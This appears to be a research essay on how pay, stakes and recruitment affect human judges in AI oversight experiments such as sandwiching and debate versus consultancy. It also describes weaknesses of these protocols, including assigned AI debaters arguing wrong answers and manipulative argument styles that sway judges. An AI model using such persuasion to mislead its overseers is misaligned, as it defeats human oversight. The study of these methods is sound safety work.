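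Until someone runs that experiment, the studies of experts and auditors give a rough estimate. The largest difference Murrie and colleagues found between experts on opposite sides was 0.85 standard deviations, or about 0.4 from a neutral position if both sides moved equally. The auditors who imagined working for the company differed from the others by nearly as much. If a stake shifted an employee's impression of two equally good models by 0.4 standard deviations, she would prefer her employer's model about 66% of the time. An employee has a larger stake than an auditor with an imaginary client, but hidden model names or clear right answers would reduce its effect.

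Developers can reply that insiders know the systems best. Anthropic points out that it is hard to have an informed opinion of a model without having used it a lot. The company also included other staff in the Opus 4.6 survey because it recognised that its heaviest users might give a distorted picture, as their work may be unusually easy to automate. Redwood Research, despite its criticism, would also rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the question than from a representative sample. Before a model's release, developers may have hardly anyone except employees to ask.

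This is a good argument for asking insiders, but expertise does not remove the bias that comes from having a stake in the result. Murrie's experts were experienced, yet those who believed the prosecution had hired them still gave offenders higher scores. A promise of confidentiality would not be enough either, because the E-Settle advisers stayed biased in private. Employees are most useful when they supply things that others can check, such as failed tasks, logs and dated forecasts. Their verdict on whether the model is safe to release deserves less weight, particularly when the company has told them what the verdict is for.

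## What does paying participants change?

Most participants in oversight experiments care about their pay but not about which AI system wins. Early experiments on MTurk suggested that higher pay mostly increases how much work people do, rather than how carefully they judge, which is what researchers often hope to improve.

Mason and Watts (2009) varied the pay for two tasks, described in *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* as ordering images and finding words among jumbled letters. Higher-paid workers completed more tasks but didn't do them any better. They also thought their work was worth more, so they may have felt no better rewarded than lower-paid workers.

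Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes, including four that paid for performance, and found little difference in the quality of work. Of those four, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers clearly improved quality over ordinary pay. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, point out that the money at stake was only three cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. They ran experiments to find out when a bonus improves quality.

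### Tasks where trying harder helps

Ho and colleagues asked 1,000 MTurk workers to find spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words that the researchers had seeded with 20 errors. Everyone expected 50 cents. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar if they found 75% of the errors that other workers found. Those offered the bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus.

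The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. In a follow-up, a five-cent bonus had little or no effect, while workers found about 1.4 more errors for each extra dollar. Targets of 25% and 75% worked about equally well, but a target of 100% did not clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up on it.

The researchers then tried a one-dollar bonus on three other tasks.

| Task | Did people who spent longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
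|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes, 0.42 more errors found per minute | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Better than any other form of pay tested |
| Reading handwriting | No | No clear effect (accuracy was already 95.2%) |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | No clear effect (accuracy was 75.4%) |

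The bonus worked on tasks that Ho and colleagues call effort-responsive, where people can do better by trying harder. A dollar bonus didn't help workers understand an accent they couldn't make out. This explanation rests on four tasks and a correlation between time spent and performance, which may exist because careful people both take longer and do better. Still, it suggests that before offering a bonus, researchers can run a small pilot at a flat rate to see whether slower participants do better.

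Oversight tasks probably differ in the same way. A rater checking a factual claim on the web can open another source, so a bonus might well improve her accuracy. A judge choosing between two mathematical proofs she can't follow has less to gain from spending another ten minutes on them.

### Flat pay is not always flat

Paying everyone an extra dollar, with no conditions, also led them to find 1.3 more errors. In the picture task, workers who received an unexpected extra dollar did no better than workers who had known about the higher pay from the start, so gratitude for a surprise bonus doesn't explain the increase.

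Ho and colleagues think the workers feared that the researchers would reject poor work. On MTurk, a rejection means no pay and a lower approval rating. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one error, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors than those without the promise. Ho and colleagues describe a worker's choice of quality *q* with this formula:

expected benefit = (base pay × chance of getting it at quality q) + (bonus × chance of getting it at quality q) − cost of producing quality q

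If base pay is guaranteed and there is no bonus, better work takes more effort but earns no more money. If workers think their work could be rejected, even a flat payment rewards quality, and a larger payment rewards it more. Mason and Watts did not find that larger payments improved quality, possibly because extra instructions told their workers how much was enough to avoid rejection.

*Crowd IQ*, another study of MTurk workers, also found that workers performed better when wrong answers could damage their reputation. It found that both paying too much and paying too little could affect performance.

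The incentives that come with a flat fee therefore depend on the work arrangement. An MTurk worker may work carefully because she fears her work will be rejected. A contractor with a guaranteed hourly wage doesn't have that fear, but she may worry about losing the contract. Researchers who report only the fee leave out part of what motivated their participants.

Changing the pay partway through a study can also affect the results. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus did not by itself affect quality or effort, but changing the bonus between two similar tasks affected both. If the same raters work first without an AI and then with one, the effect of a different bonus in the second half could be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

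### Telling workers what the work is for

Researchers can also motivate people by explaining why the work matters. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested this with 2,471 MTurk workers in the United States and India. Workers clicked on the centre of every cell in a medical image. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned ten cents for the first image, nine for the next, and so on down to two cents, and they could stop whenever they liked.

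One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that cancer researchers had more images than they could label. The video and the task screen referred to "tumor cells". A control group got the same instructions without being told the purpose, and the cells were called "objects of interest". A third group got the control instructions plus a warning that nobody would keep their work.

| | Helping cancer researchers | No purpose given | Work discarded |
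|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average earnings per hour | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Workers who knew about the cancer research were more likely to take part than the control group, and they labeled more images for less money per hour. Their accuracy was not significantly better. Workers who knew the researchers would discard their labels got through about as many images as the control group, but less carefully. Their accuracy was 7.2 percentage points lower in an analysis of individual images.

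The workers didn't know they were in an experiment, so they couldn't have been trying to confirm its hypothesis. They may still have wanted to please an employer who had just thanked them. The video combined thanks, a purpose for the task and a more interesting name for the cells, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

Accuracy may have dropped in the third group mainly because those workers had learned that nobody would check their work. Chandler and Kapelner note that this removed any incentive to be careful. In a survey afterwards, the third group found the task about as meaningful as the control group did. Ho and colleagues similarly found that workers did less when acceptance was guaranteed.

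Telling raters that their work will make AI safer might therefore get more ratings out of them without making each rating more accurate. It can also change who takes part. About a quarter of Chandler and Kapelner's workers quit before finishing an image, and fewer quit when they knew the purpose. If an oversight study gives only one arm an inspiring introduction and then compares those who finish, it compares different kinds of people as well as different conditions. Higher volume can also be a problem, since workers' labels were about 14 percentage points less accurate after their tenth image, although this may be because the workers who labelled the most images were rushing.

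### A month's income for a right answer

When bonuses are a dollar or less, one can object that people would think properly if the stakes were high. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford rewards that were very large by local standards. They offered some students a bonus of about $1.30 for a right answer and others about $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income.

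People often get the questions wrong in predictable ways. One asked for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The answer is 5, but many people say 10. Others asked for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, which people overestimate when they ignore how rare the disease is. In a logic puzzle, students chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Some students also estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, which tested whether the number shifted their estimates towards it.

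| Task | Seconds per question, $1.30 and $130 | Correct answers, $1.30 and $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball type questions | 157 and 213 | 38% and 48% |
| Rare-event probabilities, abstract version | 303 and 445 | 11% and 8% |
| Rare-event probabilities, with counts and a diagram | 369 and 560 | 25% and 33% |
| Card puzzle, abstract version | 175 and 227 | 19% and 14% |
| Card puzzle about under-age drinking | 106 and 135 | 59% and 62% |

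Students spent about 40% longer on each question when the bonus was a hundred times larger. Only the bat-and-ball questions showed a statistically significant improvement, and the irrelevant number influenced estimates as strongly as before. Across all the tasks, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers.

The researchers had asked 68 experimental economists and students of the subject to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to rise by about a quarter when the bonus went from $1.30 to $130.

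Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people reject a tempting first answer but doesn't give them a method they lack. The null results rule out gains of more than three or four points on the abstract puzzles, but gains of up to 18 points remain possible on the probability question with a diagram.

A large bonus could make a judge go back and check a fluent but wrong AI argument that she accepted because it sounded right. But if she doesn't know how to tell a valid argument from an invalid one, she will probably just spend longer reaching the same verdict. Longer response times after a bonus increase are therefore not evidence of better oversight.

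### Paying partisans for correct answers

Unlike the students in Nairobi, political supporters sometimes have a reason to give a wrong answer. For example, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the US budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, a Democrat. They may believe it, or they may be using the survey to criticise the other party.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues offered some people small payments for correct answers to questions of this kind. This shrank the gap between the two parties' supporters by more than half, and by about 80% when the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know". Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from people who gave answers that favored their party even though they knew better or knew that they didn't know.

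The E-Settle advisers, by contrast, stayed biased even when they were paid for accuracy, perhaps because they had already argued for one side. It is much harder for an adviser to undo the effects of even an hour of selective reading than for a survey respondent to drop an answer given out of loyalty.

Accuracy pay can also hide a sincere disagreement. A Republican who distrusts official statistics might give the official figure because he expects the researchers to pay for it. The partisan gap would shrink even though his belief had not changed. Similarly, an employee who believes her company's model is better might learn to give whichever verdict matches the answer key. A smaller gap under accuracy pay shows that people will change their answers for money, but some of them may be giving the answer they expect to be paid for rather than the one they believe.

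### What exactly does a bonus reward?

Researchers can pay a bonus only for something they can measure, which may not be a correct judgment. They could describe any of the following four schemes as "pay for accuracy" in a short summary of a study.

| The bonus depends on | The best way to earn it | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a known correct answer | Find the truth | The answer key has errors, or covers only easy questions |
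| Matching other raters | Give the answer most people will give | Most people miss the fault |
| Matching the researcher or client | Learn the client's opinions | The client is wrong or has a favourite |
| The probability a person states | Report her real confidence | She doesn't understand the payment rule |

Tying pay to agreement with other raters works well when most of them are right, which may be why the penalty for disagreement helped in Shaw and colleagues' experiment. But suppose a rater notices a subtle error in an AI's answer and thinks only 30% of the others will see it. If her bonus depends on agreeing with one randomly chosen rater, she has a 30% chance of earning it if she reports the error and a 70% chance if she doesn't. The scheme discourages her from reporting the errors that are most important for oversight to catch. Ho and colleagues' spelling bonus had a mild version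 of this problem, because an error that nobody else had found didn't count towards the target.

Paying people to match the client is common in rating work, where a company may compare contractors' ratings with those of its own staff. Suppose raters earn five cents for each match on 100 pairs of AI answers. The client picks the better answer in 90 pairs and a longer but worse one in the other ten. A rater who always picks the better answer earns $4.50. After some feedback, a second rater notices the client's preference for length and earns $5.00 by copying it.

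The client would record the first rater as 90% accurate and the second as 100% accurate, although the second is wrong ten times. If the client drops contractors with low scores, more of the remaining raters will share the client's mistake. A model trained on their ratings would then learn to write longer answers. This can happen even if no rater cares about pleasing the client, because the payment produces the same behaviour as a demand effect would.

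Some studies avoid the problem of agreement by asking for a probability and checking it against the truth, but a poorly chosen payment rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that answer A is correct. The researcher pays her the probability she states, in dollars, if A is correct, and one minus that probability if it is wrong. She would earn an average of 58 cents by reporting 70%, but 70 cents by reporting 100%.

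The quadratic scoring rule removes that reward. If the judge states a probability *r* that A is correct, she receives

1 − (1 − r)² dollars if A is correct, and 1 − r² dollars if A is wrong.

If her real belief is *p*, her expected payment is

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when r = p. The payments for a judge whose real belief is 70% are as follows.

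| Reported probability | Pay if A is correct | Pay if A is wrong | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

The judge earns the most on average by reporting her true belief of 70%, but reporting 80% instead costs her only one cent on average. Suppose she wants to please a researcher who hopes for confident answers, and that moving her report from 0% to 100% would be worth 20 cents to her. Adding this to the formula, as in de Quidt and colleagues' model, makes her best report r = p + 0.20/2, or 80%. If the researcher multiplied the bonus by ten, the shift would fall from ten percentage points to one. A judge who dislikes risk may also move towards 50%, where her payment doesn't depend on the answer.

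Economists have designed a variant, the binarized scoring rule, that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. In theory this keeps people's attitudes to risk from distorting their reports, but people have trouble with the rule. Gneezy's *Experimental methods* (2026) describes a test by Danz and colleagues in which participants knew the true probability and only had to report it. When the researchers explained the incentives in detail, error rates rose above 40% and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. For a short oversight study, it may be better to tell judges that an honest report earns the most, and offer the formula to anyone who asks.

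### Workers who let an AI do the task

A bonus for correct answers also rewards a participant who gets the answers from a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated, partly from their keystrokes, that 33–46% had used a language model. In a larger follow-up, the estimate was about 30% when the instructions did not mention AI. Asking workers not to use language models and making them harder to use, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

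Those experiments date from 2023 and involved writing, which is easy to hand over to a chatbot. Today's models can do much more of a rater's job, so the old percentages are a poor guide to current use. In an oversight experiment, secret use matters most among people who are supposed to work alone. If an assistant adds four points of accuracy, and 30% of the control arm get the same benefit from a chatbot in another window, the measured difference falls to 2.8 points. A larger accuracy bonus could make this worse by giving the control arm more reason to cheat, and a researcher might mistake the resulting higher scores for greater effort.

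### How studies of human-AI decisions pay people

Studies should describe their payments fully because so much depends on the details, but they often don't. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies from before the end of 2023 in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from an AI. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, 52 mentioned a bonus and 47 mentioned both.

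Most studies gave no reason for the amounts they paid. A few cited the minimum wage, a platform's advice or how long people took in a pilot, but hardly any explained the size of the bonus. Only 12 of the 97 studies discussed how the incentives might have affected their results, and five discussed how they had explained the payments to participants.

One study in the review paid $1 for taking part and $5 more for accuracy above 65%. The bonus is a strong incentive for someone who expects to score near 65%, but a weak one for someone who expects to score 40% or 90%. Another study paid five cents for each correct final prediction and deducted two cents for each wrong one, so every decision affected participants' pay. Participants in the two studies had different incentives to double-check an AI's advice, so a comparison of how much they relied on it would partly reflect the difference in pay.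 There is little direct evidence on the effect of pay, and it is mixed. Kaur and colleagues cite one study in which rewards affected people's overreliance on AI and another in which the amount at stake didn't affect their trust in a model.

Many of the researchers said they used bonuses to make their experiments more realistic, by giving participants something to lose. Gneezy objects to the assumption that money can simply substitute for real motives. Participants already have reasons to do well, such as curiosity, pride or a sense of responsibility, and a payment can weaken these while adding another. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students who received a small payment for correct answers on an IQ test did worse than students who received none, while a larger payment improved performance.

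Very large rewards can also make people perform worse. Gneezy describes experiments in which this happened on tasks involving memory, creativity and motor skill. The Nairobi students didn't generally get worse, so the effect depends on the task. Camerer and Hogarth surveyed 74 studies and found that incentives most often had no effect on average performance, though they often made people's answers less scattered.

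Participants may also infer something about the task from the size of a bonus. Gneezy cites a Swiss case in which residents became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site when they were offered money, apparently because they took the offer as a sign of danger. A judge who can earn $20 for each AI error she catches might likewise conclude that there are many errors to find, and become more suspicious than she would be at work.

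Gneezy thinks paying for performance should remain the normal practice in experimental economics. His objection matters most when a study is about motivation. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors will keep checking an AI's diagnoses after months of good results. The doctors earn a salary and check because they feel responsible for their patients. A study that pays them $5 for every error they catch could find excellent vigilance that the hospital would see only if it also paid them $5 per error.

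## What motivated the people in the main oversight experiments, and does it matter to the results?

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the first experiments on overseeing a large language model. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. The experiment tested whether people could get reliable answers from an AI that knew more than they did but often made mistakes. Participants earned the same hourly wage whether their answers were right or wrong. Several later experiments built on this one, and their participants had quite different reasons to do well.

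### Ten contractors and an unreliable assistant

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, called sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get the AI to do the task reliably without expert help, and experts judge at the end how well they succeeded. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by replacing the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. Their participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it.

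Five contractors answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology. Another five answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which is not enough time to read the story. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model, then a different 100 without it.

| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
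|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, hired the contractors and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for accuracy. The contractors sent the researchers several pages of questions and comments per person. Three Surge AI employees who recruited and managed them co-authored the paper. The contractors also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model were effective.

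The participants were therefore much more like a small contracted team than anonymous survey respondents. The instructions for the reading task said that the assistant alone would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right, and added, "We're interested in whether you can get 80 or 90% of them right." Anyone who wanted to please the researchers knew what score to aim for, but participants averaged only 76.8%, which suggests that knowing the target was not enough to reach it.

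Extra effort might add as many as six points of accuracy, according to the rough estimate for a contracted team. If it added six points only when people had the model, the model's real benefit on MMLU would be 12 points rather than the measured 18. Their lead over the model's best solo score would fall from ten points to four, so that comparison is more vulnerable.

Fatigue could also have widened the gap, because everyone worked alone only after answering 100 hard questions with help. Bowman and colleagues point out that practice would narrow it, making the assistant look less useful. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average from the first half of the assisted questions to the second, so either practice helped little or fatigue had already offset most of its benefit.

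It would take a lot of fatigue to explain the whole MMLU result. Suppose someone knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Her score is

k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 57.2% means a participant knew about 43% of the answers, while 75.4% would mean they knew about 67%. To explain the gap, fatigue would have to make people fail on over a third of the questions they could otherwise answer. Fatigue is a more plausible problem for the reading task, where a tired person skims more slowly and runs out of time.

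In each group, one contractor did far better alone than the other four did (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues left both out because sandwiching requires participants who lack some skill that the model has. They couldn't rule out cheating, but thought these two were just very good at trivia and speed-reading. The reason for excluding them is sound, but they were also the people the model could help least. If the model added nothing to their scores, including them would reduce the benefit from 18 points to about 15 on MMLU and from 28 to about 23 on QuALITY.

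### Knowing when to defer

Recchia and colleagues later obtained the data and found a problem that has little to do with motivation. On MMLU, assisted participants were less likely to be right when they sent the model more than one message. The same pattern appeared in a replication. They suggest that many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

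The formula for guessing shows how well this would work. If people know a share *k* of the answers and the model is right with probability *m* on the others, their accuracy together is

k + (1 − k) × m

With k = 0.43 and m = 0.572, the result is about 76%, very close to the 75.4% that the participants achieved. So they could have got the full benefit without finding any of the model's mistakes by questioning it. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the ones they do. Both assumptions are optimistic, so the participants may have reached their score partly through real checking.

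The link between long conversations and wrong answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, since people probably ask more about harder questions. Simple deference explains the reading task less well, because the formula predicts 72%, about five points below the actual score. Participants said they asked the model for quotations and then searched the story for them, which is a real form of oversight.

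If participants mostly deferred on MMLU, their motives had little effect on the result, because deferring takes almost no effort and an eager participant would gain little more from it than a bored one. But the benefit would then depend on people knowing things the model doesn't, so it would disappear as models learn more, however hard people tried.

### Does more effort help?

Recchia and colleagues tried to prevent this strategy by choosing subjects that their participants knew little about. In their preliminary study of 192 people, those who only questioned the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who first read a one-turn debate, in which the model argued once for each answer, were right 73% of the time. The debates made no significant difference overall, but they improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong.

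The debates may have improved those answers through their arguments or simply by hinting that the model could be wrong. People who read the debates moved less towards the model's answer, whether or not it was right. Useful counterarguments would have this effect, but so would a participant's belief that the researchers wanted her to be sceptical.

The preliminary study also included a randomized test of incentives. Half of the participants knew that they could earn an extra £6, which made no significant difference to their accuracy. But the bonus depended on whether another AI would improve by ten percentage points on 72 similar questions after imitating the participant's way of questioning the model. Nobody earned it, and participants had no obvious way to try. The result therefore doesn't show that a simple bonus for correct answers would also fail to improve accuracy.

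For their main study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 UK freelancers through Upwork. All had already done a short version of the task and seemed committed and cooperative. They answered 48 questions over several weeks and were asked to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online while recording their screens. Everyone saw an AI's answer and reasoning, and half also received an AI-written list of questions to research.

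| Group | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% |
| AI's answer plus the list of research questions | 73% |
| AI's answer only | 74% |
| No AI (ten people, not randomly assigned) | 73% |

The first wave of freelancers earned $840, plus $100 if they explained their reasoning. In that wave, people with the list scored 72%, and those without it scored 74%. The second wave earned $860, plus $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, for a possible bonus of $675. In that wave, people with the list scored 75%, and those without it scored 74%.

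The bonus may have removed the disadvantage of having the list, but Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions at the same time, and the second wave had only 39 people. People who had only the AI's answer were equally accurate in both waves. Even with the bonus, judges were not clearly better than the AI.

The group with the list may even have done worse because they wanted to do what the client asked. Their instructions were to take the AI's questions seriously and follow any that seemed useful. Experts considered only about 40% of the questions likely to help, so an obedient freelancer could waste much of the 20 minutes on the others. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some people followed the list mechanically.

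The scores of people who saw the AI's answer were also unusually similar, with a standard deviation of four to six percentage points, compared with 12 among the ten people without AI. We would expect this if most people ended up agreeing with the AI, because anyone who always copied it would score exactly 75%. After their research, the people who saw the AI's answer were more confident in it, even when it was wrong and they stood to lose $15.

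Two of the ten people without AI scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen its answer. Two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small, so the top scores may reflect unusual skill, but they show that a person could find most of the right answers online. Effort alone probably won't help much if people use it to collect support for an answer they have already read.

### Debates at a university and through a contractor platform

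The main alternative to chatting with one AI is debate. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions the adviser. In most of these studies, the assigned answer has a 50% chance of being wrong.

In two 2022 papers, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns on hard questions from QuALITY. These debates did not improve judges' accuracy, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Recchia and colleagues cite Parrish's work as an example of tying pay to the quality of answers, so a lack of financial incentives is not an obvious explanation for this result.

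*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates on questions from the same collection. Debaters could read the story and quote from it, while judges saw only the arguments and quotations. The 19 participants, all employees of New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were students on the university's debate team, and six belonged to the research team.

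Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies with a person. The university paid by the hour whatever their score, but they also competed on a leaderboard. A judge's score for each debate was

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where *p* is the probability she gave to the correct answer at the end and *t* is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who gave the right answer a 90% chance lost 0.15 points before the penalty for extra rounds. One who gave it 50% lost one point, and one who gave it 10% lost 3.3. As with the quadratic rule, the best strategy was to report one's real confidence.

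This group had some of the strongest motives in the field. Six people judged and debated in their own study. The students had chosen debating as a hobby, so they may have preferred debates to consultancies. Judges said consultancies felt considerably harder. If they put less effort into consultancies, debate would look better than it is.

The length of the sessions is evidence against this. Judges continued consultancies for an average of 4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7 for debates. They continued for longer than the leaderboard rewarded, since their average score in consultancies with a person was −1.24, while a judge who stopped immediately and answered 50% would have scored −1. Long sessions could reflect confusion more than effort, but the judges did not give up early.

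Debaters' motives could also affect the results. Someone who hoped that debate would work, and who had to defend the wrong answer, could make debate look effective by arguing badly. A separate leaderboard for people defending wrong answers gave them a reason to argue well. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters may still have given up too easily, though they present this as a limit of skill and persistence, not a sign of bias.

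The order of the work is harder to dismiss. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed consultancy in June, and the people taking part changed over the months. The difference between debate and consultancy was still significant after adjusting for who the judge was, but only just (p = 0.049). This adjustment doesn't remove the effect of practice, because judges saw the correct answer after every session and met to discuss what had gone wrong. By the time these meetings became regular, they were mostly about consultancies and AI debaters. The meetings may have helped judges question consultants, but dishonest consultants also learned from them how to hide evidence.

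In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference with AI debaters and less unusual judges. They recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and kept 21 after a training phase and a test. Accuracy was 88% after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when judges saw only the question and the possible answers.

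The researchers chose the 21 judges for how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They didn't use the answer key because a real overseer of advanced AI would not have one. But selecting for agreement can favor people who make the same mistakes, as can paying raters bonuses for matching each other. The 88% accuracy is therefore a good estimate only for a workforce chosen in the same way. The gap between debate and consultancy depends less on this selection, unless careful judges benefit more than others from hearing two sides.

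Recruitment, bonuses and feedback can't easily explain why Parrish found no benefit while the later studies did. Parrish's short debates didn't help even though pay was tied to quality, and the New York University study found a benefit with flat pay. Khan and colleagues also found a benefit, without competitive debaters. Training may have contributed, since both later studies prepared their judges for the task, but those judges also had longer debates and quotations they could trust.

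Michael and colleagues' AI debates show why the format and the debaters matter. When GPT-4 argued, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. The judges came from the same pool of motivated, coached people who did ten percentage points better with human debates than with human consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and argued badly for wrong answers, so hearing a second copy of it added little. But with 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way, so AI debate could still have had a ten-point benefit.

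### Judges chosen for their beliefs

A judge who already has a strong opinion may care more about defending it than about a bonus. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied this with claims about COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 people on Prolific, for about $16 an hour, and selected 68. Half held mainstream views, and the rest believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines don't work. The researchers tested claims about climate change only with AI judges.

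| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical judges, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All judges, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The judges in the two conditions were not the same. All 68 people did consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had already practised with an average of nearly seven consultancies.

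The debate judges were two points more accurate even before they heard any arguments, which leaves about eight of the ten points to explain. Debate may account for all eight, but people who think carefully about arguments probably learn more from hearing both sides, so selection may account for some. Comparing the 51 people's accuracy in debates with their accuracy in their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection, though not the effect of practice.

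Sceptics may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. They answered a survey about vaccines and masks, then judged the same claim before and after talking to an AI. A sceptic who thought the university researchers hoped to change her mind could give the answer she expected scientists to give. Such answers would make sceptics look more accurate after both debates and consultancies, and they did improve after both. The AI may also have corrected some mistaken beliefs. Without a measure of what sceptics thought the study was about, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from trying to please the researchers.

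### Judges who take part once

Two large experiments from October 2026 did not involve long relationships with judges. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people on Prolific. The judges answered a question about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and then read a debate or questioned a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

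Everyone answered the same kind of question before and after, which is the cue that Orne described. Here, changing one's answer could raise accuracy even without learning anything, because the debate group started out mostly wrong. If a share *s* of judges switch at random and initial accuracy is *a*, the new accuracy is

a + s × (1 − 2a)

With a = 0.413, accuracy rises to 50% if half the judges switch. Random switching could therefore explain up to about nine of the 16 points, but it would have left the consultancy group almost unchanged.

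Other results from the same study make this explanation less likely. Two more groups read debates before discussing them with other people or with AIs. Their accuracy began at 52.0% and 50.5%, where random switching would make almost no difference, and rose to 63.0% and 54.3% before any discussion. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so most of the benefit probably came from the debates themselves.

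Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, hid their hypothesis more carefully. Each of 369 people on Prolific read one debate about a detective story and then named a culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style of argument, such as needless jargon, and judges were more likely to choose that side. The researchers mentioned bias only after the verdict. They also gave the manipulative style to the side accusing the real culprit in some debates and to the side accusing an innocent suspect in others, so judges trying to please them by choosing correctly would not have produced this result.

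Liu and colleagues paid judges $4.50 for about 15 minutes and another $0.50 if they were right. Judges also had reason to fear having their work rejected, since only people with a perfect approval record could take part. They had to read each speech in order and wait before continuing, and 31 of 400 people were excluded for reading too fast or failing a question about the story. The judges were therefore probably more attentive than participants in an ordinary online study, but manipulation still worked on them.

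Another experiment, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), dealt with the motives of people who don't get the AI. Participants reviewed court cases in which the person being sued had not responded. Those with and without an AI assistant worked in separate rooms and didn't know about the other group, so those without it had no reason to feel left out or to try to beat it. Participants received a $100 gift card and a free dinner. The software marked any requirement still unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied, so a tired reviewer would look lenient, and an assistant that only saved time could seem to improve people's judgment.

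### The size of the gap

Debate beat consultancy by ten points in three studies, which used university debaters (Michael and colleagues), contractors (Khan and colleagues) and selected judges (Rahman and colleagues). The gap was nine points in Carro and colleagues' study, where people took part only once. If coaching or loyalty to the researchers had produced the advantage, it should have been much larger among people who worked with them for months. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks differed and each gap has a wide margin of error, but it still makes motivation unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

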